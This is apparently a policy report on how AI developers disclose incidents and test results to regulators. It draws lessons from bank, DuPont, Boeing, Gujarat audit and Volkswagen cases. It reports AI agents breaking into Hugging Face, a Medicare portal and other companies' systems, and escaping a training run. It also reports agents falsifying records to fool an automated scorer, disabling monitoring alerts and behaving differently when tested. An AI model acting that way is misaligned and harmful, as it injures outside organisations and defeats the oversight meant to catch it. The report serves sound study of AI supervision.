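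California later said OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its own chronology, OpenAI gives more credit to its monitoring, but even by that account the 19 July alert concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face supplied the evidence that connected that intrusion to the attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that its agents had harmed anyone else.

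### What METR could examine

Nearly all the evidence about what OpenAI knew, and when, comes from OpenAI. The company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also invited METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour alongside a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists in unusual detail what OpenAI gave the three investigators and what they could not examine.

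| | What the investigators had | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits | The original plan was for two days |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part in the attack | They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
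| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all transcripts from 7 July onwards | The earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope |
| Questions | Seven, mainly about what the agents did and why | The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was out of scope |
| Publication | They could describe the scope and terms of their work | OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

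The investigators' return visits gave them more complete data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that this sample was incomplete, and OpenAI later gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. To check the larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

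With the fuller records, Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their test answers. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples the investigators found were small experiments.

Wijk and colleagues had far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This model had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They also say they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

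They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. Their work is therefore good independent evidence of how the agents behaved in mid-July, but not of when OpenAI's managers should have understood the danger or how promptly they told governments. They also had less access than METR had proposed after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

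### Why Brussels heard and California's law did not apply

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before announcing them publicly, The Indian Express reported. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found evidence of its involvement on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission can have had at most about a day's notice before the announcement. The officials expected both companies to send more information.

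OpenAI's notice came well within the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Both companies had signed the Code and would soon face the Commission's enforcement powers, so they had good reason to be forthcoming even though the AI Act may not cover models in testing. Early notice to the Commission therefore more likely reflects their commitments under the Code than a legal requirement.

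California's reporting law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, even though OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold, probably because the break-in caused no injury or catastrophic harm.

The Act also covers some deception by models that injures nobody, and METR's evidence of falsified transcripts is relevant to that clause. But Greenblatt (2026) wrote, in a shorter post with the same title as the full study, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. The state's conclusion is defensible on that evidence, although only OpenAI held the transcripts until it let the investigators read them at the end of July.

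An incident below the threshold can still come to the state's attention in other ways. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He already had a relationship with OpenAI, having approved its restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments. It is not known whether OpenAI contacted him before its public announcement.

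Other states had to ask for information, and in August a coalition of 15 demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, described OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used the model that drove the attack, and that it never meant to release it. "Released" may have been loose wording, but it could also mean that the states had only a vague picture of what had happened.

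### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government learned of the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, from an email OpenAI sent to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency affected.

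OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. It found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had logged the access by 12 August, 55 days into the 84-day period. OpenAI knew about the breach for the remaining 29 days but did not tell the government.

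OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Wanting to get the facts right is an ordinary reason for delay, since early accounts of a security breach are often wrong. But OpenAI had told Hugging Face of a probable connection on the day it found one, and could have sent Australia a similar warning.

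The company made other disclosures while it held the information back. On 26 August, two weeks after logging the Australian access, it published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. The report covered other organisations whose systems the agents had entered during that attack, a scope that excluded the Australian access. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

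The evidence of late reporting is stronger in this case than in the other three. The delay could have mattered, because a government cannot repair a weakness in its website, or check whether anyone else has used it, until it knows the weakness exists. There is no good evidence that OpenAI planned to conceal the breach permanently. Australia's systems had not detected the access, so the government might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not reported it.

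Services Australia was slow too. Its staff read the email on 11 September but did not notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI may have made the message look less urgent by sending it to a public inbox, but that does not explain the whole delay.

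Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's notification unacceptable and set up a taskforce to review the incident. He also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the agent. Australia plans to introduce an AI law in 2027, according to Information Age. OpenAI therefore probably had no AI-specific duty to report the breach, though other laws may have applied.

### A public wiki and a search of old tests

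The German case differs because part of the evidence was public. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, studied DseWiki, a site that software developers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, exchange answers and leave hints for later agents. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, ABC Color reported. Some agents also tried to exploit weaknesses in the site.

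Outsiders could read and count the edits without OpenAI's help, so the edits themselves were not private risk data. But OpenAI would be best placed to confirm that the agents were its own, identify the models and explain what they had been doing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when. A report sent before the researchers published would show that the company had volunteered the information, while one sent afterwards might have contained little that was new to the Commission.

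OpenAI has not made clear when it first knew about the wiki. Several of its researchers told METR's team that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. People at OpenAI therefore knew about the general pattern by the time of those interviews in July and August, but they may not have known about the wiki. The available dates are too incomplete to show whether OpenAI withheld anything.

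Anthropic's case is also hard to judge. The company announced on 30 July that some Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests went back to April. Anthropic held records of the intrusions but seems not to have known about them until it reviewed past test runs.

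Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. If OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, the company quickly found incidents it had overlooked for up to three months. The Commission knew before the public did, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to have said how long the company took to inform the Commission after finding the first intrusion.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

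California had received no incident report under SB 53, so it used its ordinary investigative powers. In September, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. His office disclosed the subpoena on 1 October. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described it as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity risks. OpenAI said at the time that it would provide information about the incident and its response.

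On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate protection. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His press statement called these "80 known incidents". By the time he sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both numbers are right and are based on the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported no more than a third of the incidents.

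As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, the total counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported. It does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 cyberattacks. Some incidents could be minor, such as an agent opening a forbidden web page and doing nothing else. The number could also be too low, because it includes only the incidents OpenAI noticed. Bonta says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

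California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

The dispute is mainly about the details of the incidents behind the total. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe the full set of incidents and of answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says the messages gave only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. If he is right, OpenAI disclosed how often it had lost control but withheld much of what the state needed to judge how serious the incidents were.

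OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He cited its detailed technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI developer had identified, and that the company would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

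Both sides have evidence. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face attack than SB 53 required, and it let outsiders read over a thousand transcripts. But its openness about one well-known attack does not show that it was equally open about the others. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to redact some information, such as protecting the organisations its agents had reached. It also had reason to be careful with an official who could use its answers against it in court.

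California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, those penalties would total only $400,000, although it might count violations differently. The lawsuit also gives Bonta another way to demand documents, which could provide the missing details.

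Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. There had apparently been no further filings by then.

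## How far AI reporting resembles the older cases

Like DuPont and Boeing, AI developers are usually the first to judge whether the law requires them to report a danger. They resemble banks less. Trading losses and loan defaults show within months or years whether a bank underestimated its risks, but nothing comparable yet tests a developer's estimate of a catastrophic risk. AI supervisors have some help that the older supervisors lacked, because developers publish a good deal about their models and two government institutes test some of them before release. Much of this help depends on the developers' consent.

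### Six cases side by side

The table's entries for the US state laws and the EU rules describe what a developer could do, because nobody has yet shown that a developer subject to them hid a result.

| Case | What the firm held | How it shaped, or could shape, the supervisor's picture | Who first decided what to report | How the gap came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Estimates of their own losses and defaults | Low estimates where these reduced required capital | Supervisors fixed the figures to report, and banks chose many of the assumptions | Researchers compared estimates with later losses and defaults | Months for trading losses, years for loans |
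| DuPont | Blood and water tests for PFOA | Not reporting, and an incomplete answer in 1997 | DuPont | An opposing lawyer obtained documents | Nearly 20 years for the pregnancy results |
| Boeing | Changes to MCAS and simulator results | Telling one FAA office but not another | Boeing, partly through staff who acted for the FAA | Investigations after two crashes | More than two years |
| US state laws | Assessments of internal use | Summaries that leave out important details | The developer | A watchdog alleged an omission from public documents | California's law took effect only in January 2026 |
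| EU rules | Test results and records | Choosing which evaluations are relevant | The developer, though the AI Office can ask for more | The Commission found volunteered information insufficient | Formal requests began four weeks after the powers did |
| Agent incidents | Logs of what agents did | Late notice to Australia and, California alleges, too little detail | The developer, often with no law that clearly applied | Hugging Face noticed an intruder; developers searched old records | About ten days for Hugging Face, 84 for Australia |

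Routine reports exposed few of these gaps. The most serious became known through a lawsuit, two crashes and an attack that the victim noticed. The main exception is the Australian breach, which the company responsible disclosed to the government.

Banks had the least freedom to stay silent. They had to report a figure whatever it was, so any bank that shaped its figure did so through the assumptions behind it. The EU's Model Report may have a similar effect, because a developer must submit one for each of its most advanced models on the market but decides which evaluations are relevant.

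The delays in the AI cases look short beside DuPont's, but the table can include only delays that somebody has found. A similar table from 1999 would have left out the pregnancy results, which DuPont had held for 18 years by then. The AI rules and incidents are too recent for a delay that long.

### Needing the facts before being able to demand them

Supervisors in the older cases knew which firms they oversaw. A bank needs a licence, an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, and DuPont's plant was easy to see. But a company that trains a powerful AI model and uses it only on its own computers may never have to approach a supervisor.

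A supervisor normally establishes that the law covers an activity, demands information about it and then checks whether the firm complies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that this process becomes circular for models an AI company uses internally. Whether the law covers such a model can depend on how much computing the company used for training, what the model can do and how staff use it. The company holds these facts, and the supervisor can compel it to reveal them only after establishing that the law applies. With a released model, customers, researchers and competitors at least have some clues.

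The paper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But officials can't send a request to a company they don't know is covered. The bill also bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access to it. A company could therefore ignore its duties for years while using a model internally, and officials would probably find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

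This circularity is less of a problem for the best-known developers than the example suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly deny that they train advanced models, and few other companies can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one, so officials can often guess whom to ask. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years.

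Officials cannot learn from registration which models a developer runs internally or what those models can do. A supervisor that can demand documents still has to know what to ask for, and it may not know that the relevant model exists. California's attorney general was able to subpoena OpenAI under his ordinary powers, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was already public.

Clear authority alone would not be enough. EPA had the power to question DuPont and used it in 1997, yet it did not get the pregnancy results. AI supervisors may have to overcome an extra obstacle, the circle described in the paper, before they reach the ones EPA faced.

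### What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing the model's tests and safeguards, sometimes in more than 100 pages. Boeing, by contrast, left MCAS out of its pilots' manuals. A good system card may give regulators much of what the developer knows about a released model from the tests it chose to include, but it gives them little about internal use or what the developer learns after publication.

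Developers have also disclosed incidents that embarrassed them. One disclosure concerned an agent in Australia's Medicare portal that Australia had not detected, and Anthropic found and announced break-ins by its own models. Outsiders might not otherwise have learned of these incidents, but the disclosures don't show how many others remained undisclosed. If California's count is right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of its losses of control.

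*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) has a much larger sample, although it concerns what companies told investors. Companies listed in the United States must warn investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and searched US securities filings for the companies involved. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. They sorted the incidents by kind of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and checked whether the company had mentioned that kind of risk.

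| What the company did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the kind of risk | 950 | 50.0% |
| Mentioned it both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Mentioned it only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Mentioned it before but not afterwards | 7 | 0.4% |

The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a risk they had already mentioned led to harm, they seldom added anything specific. Meta, for example, added AI agents to a warning about its products without acknowledging that the harm had already occurred.

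The filings covered 67% of technical failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm that its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet's filings never mentioned that kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mostly disclose harms that could cost them money. Their study did not measure those costs, so some companies may have left out risks that investors would have cared about.

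Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving a kind of risk the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, the method favors companies, because it counts even a vague warning about the right kind of risk as disclosure. AI models did most of the classification, though they agreed closely with a human coder on samples.

The study can't directly measure the gap between what companies know and what their supervisors know, because a company may leave an incident out of its filings and still report it to a supervisor. The databases also rely on media coverage, so they miss incidents that only the company knows about, and the sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was filing with the securities regulator. The findings are more useful as evidence of how a reporting standard affects what companies disclose. Companies that have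 to report what matters to investors tend to leave out harms to other people, so a supervisor that wants to learn of those harms needs a standard that requires companies to report them.

### Governments that test the models themselves

A government that tests a model doesn't have to rely on the developer's choice of results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

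In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from its parent agency, NIST, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web described the arrangement as voluntary and the centre as having no statutory authority, which would leave all five companies free to withdraw.

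The US centre has since become harder to assess from outside. It has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. One director lasted only days and the next a few months. The centre, whose new name refers to "Super Intelligence", receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

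The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not release the text at the time (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what developers have agreed to show.

AISI has more money, but its access is less assured because the leading developers are in the United States. On 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Four days later a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

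Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by September AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. That month, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI before US authorities had reviewed them. A supervisor can therefore be denied access to a model because another government has intervened, even if the developer is willing to share it.

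In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that testing would continue but did not promise permanent access. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

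The institutes can learn much of what developers know about the dangerous capabilities of the models they receive, especially when they can test without safeguards. They learn less about incidents and internal use, because access to a model does not include access to the developer's logs. Their findings may also not reach the officials who enforce the law. California and the EU's AI Office cannot use the US centre's unpublished results unless the centre shares them privately.

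### When the developer is unsure too

Developers are often unsure what their own models can do. This narrows the supervisory information gap, because the gap includes only what developers know and regulators don't, but it doesn't reduce the risk from dangers that nobody can yet detect.

The firms in the older cases also lacked knowledge about their risks, so OpenAI's ignorance about its agents is less of a difference than it may seem. DuPont had data on too few pregnancies to know what caused the birth defects, and Boeing had not tested its main assumption about pilots. OpenAI could also have learned some of what it didn't know with little effort.

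AI makes some of this uncertainty harder to resolve, because a test result can depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a certain cyberattack each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The tester then has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. Better tools or instructions could raise the chance of success further. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could stop early. To interpret a failed attack, a supervisor needs to know how many attempts the tester allowed, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were switched on.

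Familiar tests can also mislead, since a model that has learned the answers may score well without having the underlying skill. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops tests with the US centre, argues that models learn widely shared tests, so governments need some that the models have never seen. His company has an interest in this argument. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one result of this work, 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Models usually answered the questions even when they identified a possible dangerous use.

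A more difficult problem is that some models behave differently when tested. Volkswagen rigged its emissions tests deliberately, but an AI model may learn to do something similar during training without anyone intending it, and its developer may sincerely believe the results it reports. Even full access to the test records might not reveal the problem. A supervisor would have a better chance of noticing it by comparing those records with the model's ordinary work, but California's law does not require developers to hand over records of internal use.

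Even an accurate report can soon go out of date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of a company that assesses an internal model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may have abilities that the January assessment did not cover. The company can make such changes freely because no customers need a stable version, and it can turn one model into several variants. In California and New York, developers set their own criteria for new disclosures, so they may treat each small change as too minor to report even if the combined effect is large.

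An AI supervisor that receives a test result even a year late may learn about a model that the company has already replaced. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing, whose description of MCAS was accurate until the company redesigned the system. DuPont's 1981 blood tests were still useful to EPA in 2001 because PFOA had not changed.

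## Checking what firms report: audits, inspections and independent tests

Supervisors that cannot repeat a firm's measurements often require the firm to hire an outside auditor. Public companies hire auditors to check their accounts, and many governments rely on private auditors for food safety and pollution. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract others. The Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA had a similar conflict of interest. An experiment with factories in western India measured how much this conflict distorts reports and tested a way to reduce it.

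### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

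Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported. The pollution control board distrusted the audits so much that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

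Working with the board, the researchers took all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
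- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

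| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings, for all pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also overstated pollution at some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure just below the limit cost less than measuring the real one.

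The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment. When the board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%.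 Plants seem to have responded to more accurate reporting only where they expected the board to act on it.

This effect shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped, but Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants that produced them had long records of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy may have helped, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began. But the changes probably depend on one another. With higher fees alone, auditors could keep the extra money without doing better audits, and with back-checks alone, plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. Together, the changes make lying risky. An auditor who invented readings at ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, would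 have about an 11% chance of avoiding back-checks entirely.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The researchers also warn that the results might weaken after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Why doubling inspections did little

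A regulator could bypass auditors and send its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a second experiment, which doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. An earlier version of the study reported that the extra visits more than doubled a plant's chance of being cited for a violation but did not make the regulator more likely to find the extreme polluters.

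When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

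An agency gets less from each inspector it hires when it knows little about the plants it regulates. Suppose that 10 out of 200 plants are extremely dirty and the agency can visit 20. If it picks plants at random, it should find one of the ten. If it can narrow the search to 40 suspicious plants that include eight of the ten, the same 20 visits should find four.

Random selection worked well for back-checks in one experiment but not for inspections in the other, because the two serve different purposes. A back-check tests whether a report is true, and it deters lying best when auditors cannot predict which reports will be checked. An inspection looks for the worst dangers, and a supervisor will find more of those by following whatever clues it has.

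### How Volkswagen passed its tests

An honest tester can still get the wrong answer if the firm controls the conditions of the test. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder that day. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and lower their emissions during them.

In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned on the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen later admitted installing such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

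Researchers with no official role exposed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the California regulator's laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The council had expected American diesel cars to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe.

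The engineers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted what the software did in September 2015, after regulators had kept testing the cars and refused to approve its next models. The engineers' independent results gave regulators a reason to doubt the company, but regulators needed their own tests and their power over approvals to get an admission.

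The European Commission's research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and a European Parliament inquiry later criticised the Commission and national governments for responding slowly. Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as a laboratory test. The first version of the road test allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later versions tightened this. Since 2020, the Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, and national authorities have had to check cars already on sale.

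The road test still has rules about temperature, altitude and driving style, so manufacturers know roughly what to prepare for. But it is much harder for a car to detect than a test on rollers. Where they can, supervisors should test a product in conditions that the firm does not set and the product cannot easily detect.

### What an AI supervisor could borrow

AI developers generally choose the outsiders who test their models. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to be financially independent, but the developer still picks them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it isn't paid.

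A supervisor of AI developers could copy much of Gujarat's audit design. It could assign evaluators at random from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. Few organisations are qualified for the work, so there might often be only two or three to pick from, but the developer still could not choose the most lenient one.

Back-checks would be harder for AI models than for factories, because a textile plant usually emits much the same pollutants a week later, while a developer may have retrained or deleted its model by then. METR could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. A supervisor that wanted to repeat tests would need developers to keep an unchanged copy of every version they assess. Paying evaluators for accuracy also requires a correct answer to check their findings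 against. That might work for measuring how often a model completes a particular cyberattack, but probably not for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

Some AI models also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the rate of remarks by OpenAI's o3 model about being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of its training. The paper also describes Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that tended to chase high scores. Anthropic's automated tests detected no severe misalignment in it, yet it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

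The nearest equivalent of a road test for an AI model is to examine what it does in its ordinary work. An evaluator, rather than the developer, could draw a random sample of the model's internal tasks. Evaluators could also examine versions saved during training, because a model may show worrying behaviour partway through and then stop showing it but keep the tendency.

Unannounced visits, which inspectors already make to nuclear sites, drug factories and restaurant kitchens, would make it harder for a firm to prepare a favourable picture. Charnock and colleagues point out that an AI developer would need time to vet the visitors and arrange secure access, which makes a surprise visit difficult. An evaluator who already has a desk in the building and a company laptop avoids most of that problem.

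### The terms for evaluators inside a developer

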